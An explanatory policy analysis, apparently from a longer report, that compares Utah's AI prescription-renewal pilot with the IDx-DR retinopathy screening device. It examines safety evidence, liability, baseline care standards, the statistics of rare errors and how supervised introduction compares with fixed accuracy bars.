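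After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the possible harm from each disagreement between its system and the doctors, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the state considers harm to typical users unlikely. A doctor was still authorising every prescription at that stage, so the safety record reflects the doctors' decisions as well as the system's.

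### Objections and liability

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the letter. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but later set up a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that a doctor's review would become occasional instead of continuous.

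Another weakness is that the doctor who wrote the original prescription may not hear about the renewal. Doctronic relies on patients to tell that doctor, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although the company also sends its renewals to Surescripts.

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah also promised not to discipline doctors whose only involvement is being named as the prescriber on the system's renewals. Patients can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance and must cover any claims against the state offices involved.

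Public Citizen argues that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid the same accountability. The agreement partly addresses this by protecting the named doctors from discipline and leaving the company open to lawsuits. But it doesn't determine how a court would divide the blame among Doctronic, the named doctor and the pharmacist who filled the prescription. The maker of IDx-DR has gone further by accepting liability in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

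### Is current care the right standard?

Supporters of both systems can argue that software should have to beat the care people now get, which may be no care at all. The argument is strong for eye screening, because in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining the retina detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy. If half of them see an ophthalmologist, ordinary care would find between 17 and 37 cases. IDx-DR would find about 87 if everyone took the test. But a referral only helps patients who go, and if half of those 87 went, about 44 would reach a specialist.

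The main reply is that "no care" is the wrong comparison for people who would otherwise have had a full examination. IDx-DR screens for only one disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. It wasn't designed to find glaucoma, and its labelling includes advice to have a separate check. But a patient who takes a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy could end up worse off.

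Utah also uses current care as its standard for renewals. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considers whether the system should need access to a patient's full medical record, and compares it with ordinary renewals, which often involve little individual review. Doctronic likewise says that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The point is reasonable, but a doctor who approves a renewal in seconds may have known the patient for years.

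The argument is weaker here because the two kinds of error do different harm. If IDx-DR misses a case, the disease is no worse than it would have been without the test. A wrong renewal can itself injure someone, for example by supplying apixaban to a patient who has started to bleed internally. Going without medicine can be dangerous too, so the comparison has to include both. Let $a$ be the share of users who would otherwise have gone without their medicine, $h$ the average harm of that gap, $e$ the extra share of users who get a wrong renewal because of the system, and $L$ the average harm of a wrong renewal. The system does more good than harm if

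$$a h > e L$$

If 10% of users would otherwise have gone without their medication, and a wrong renewal does ten times as much harm as a gap in treatment, the system can add up to one wrong renewal per 100 users before it does more harm than good. Utah doesn't yet have these numbers. Its AI office said after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits, and the agreement doesn't require anyone to measure how often ordinary renewals go wrong. A rule like the European draft's "No decrease" clause would make that measurement necessary.

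### Does agreement with doctors show safety?

A renewal system can be dangerous even if doctors agree with most of its decisions. If doctors agree with 9,700 of 10,000 renewals, and five of the other 300 could have killed someone, correcting those five would raise the agreement rate only from 97% to 97.05%.

A small sample may contain no such errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and each patient has one renewal, there is a 78% chance that none appears among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance among the first 1,250. After that, doctors would check at most a tenth of the renewals, so at least nine out of ten dangerous ones would go unchecked.

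The doctors also judged each renewal using only the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctors might miss the danger too, and the error would count as an agreement.

A system that always agreed with doctors would repeat their mistakes. One that matched the ophthalmologists in the earlier studies would have missed at least 27% of the cases of retinopathy, and perhaps two-thirds. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by using better photographs and a panel of expert readers as its reference.

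The agreement rate is worth measuring because low agreement would be a useful warning, and the state doesn't rely on it alone in the pilot. The list of permitted drugs, the pharmacists and the ban on controlled substances all limit the damage a mistake can do. The state also looks at how serious each disagreement was, but the severity ratings came from the developer and covered only those cases, so a dangerous renewal that the doctor also approved would not have been rated.

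A more direct test would use simulated patients with known dangers, such as a pregnant woman asking for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list that can harm a fetus. If the system stopped all of 300 such requests, the rule of three would support a claim that it misses fewer than 1% of the dangers represented in the test. The IDx-DR researchers similarly recruited extra high-risk patients, which allowed them to report results for sight-threatening disease separately.

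### Fixed bars or supervised introduction

Setting the required accuracy before a trial makes it possible for a product to fail. IDx-DR's developer couldn't change the software during the trial or choose a more favorable measure afterwards. It also had to give FDA a protocol defining which later software changes would need a new submission. But even a trial of 900 people provides little evidence about rare errors. The photographs included only 38 cases of sight-threatening disease, so the confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 86% to nearly 100%.

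Supervised introduction can collect evidence for much longer, and from the people who use the system. It also lets doctors stop mistakes while the developer learns from them. In Utah's version, though, supervision decreases after a certain number of patients, whatever the results. The state can end the agreement at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify what result would lead the state to do so.

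The system may also change over time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. Doing so would lower the acceptance threshold in response to the test cases, so the 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the system in use. Utah could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum rate of serious errors for each phase and restarting the count after any major change to the software.
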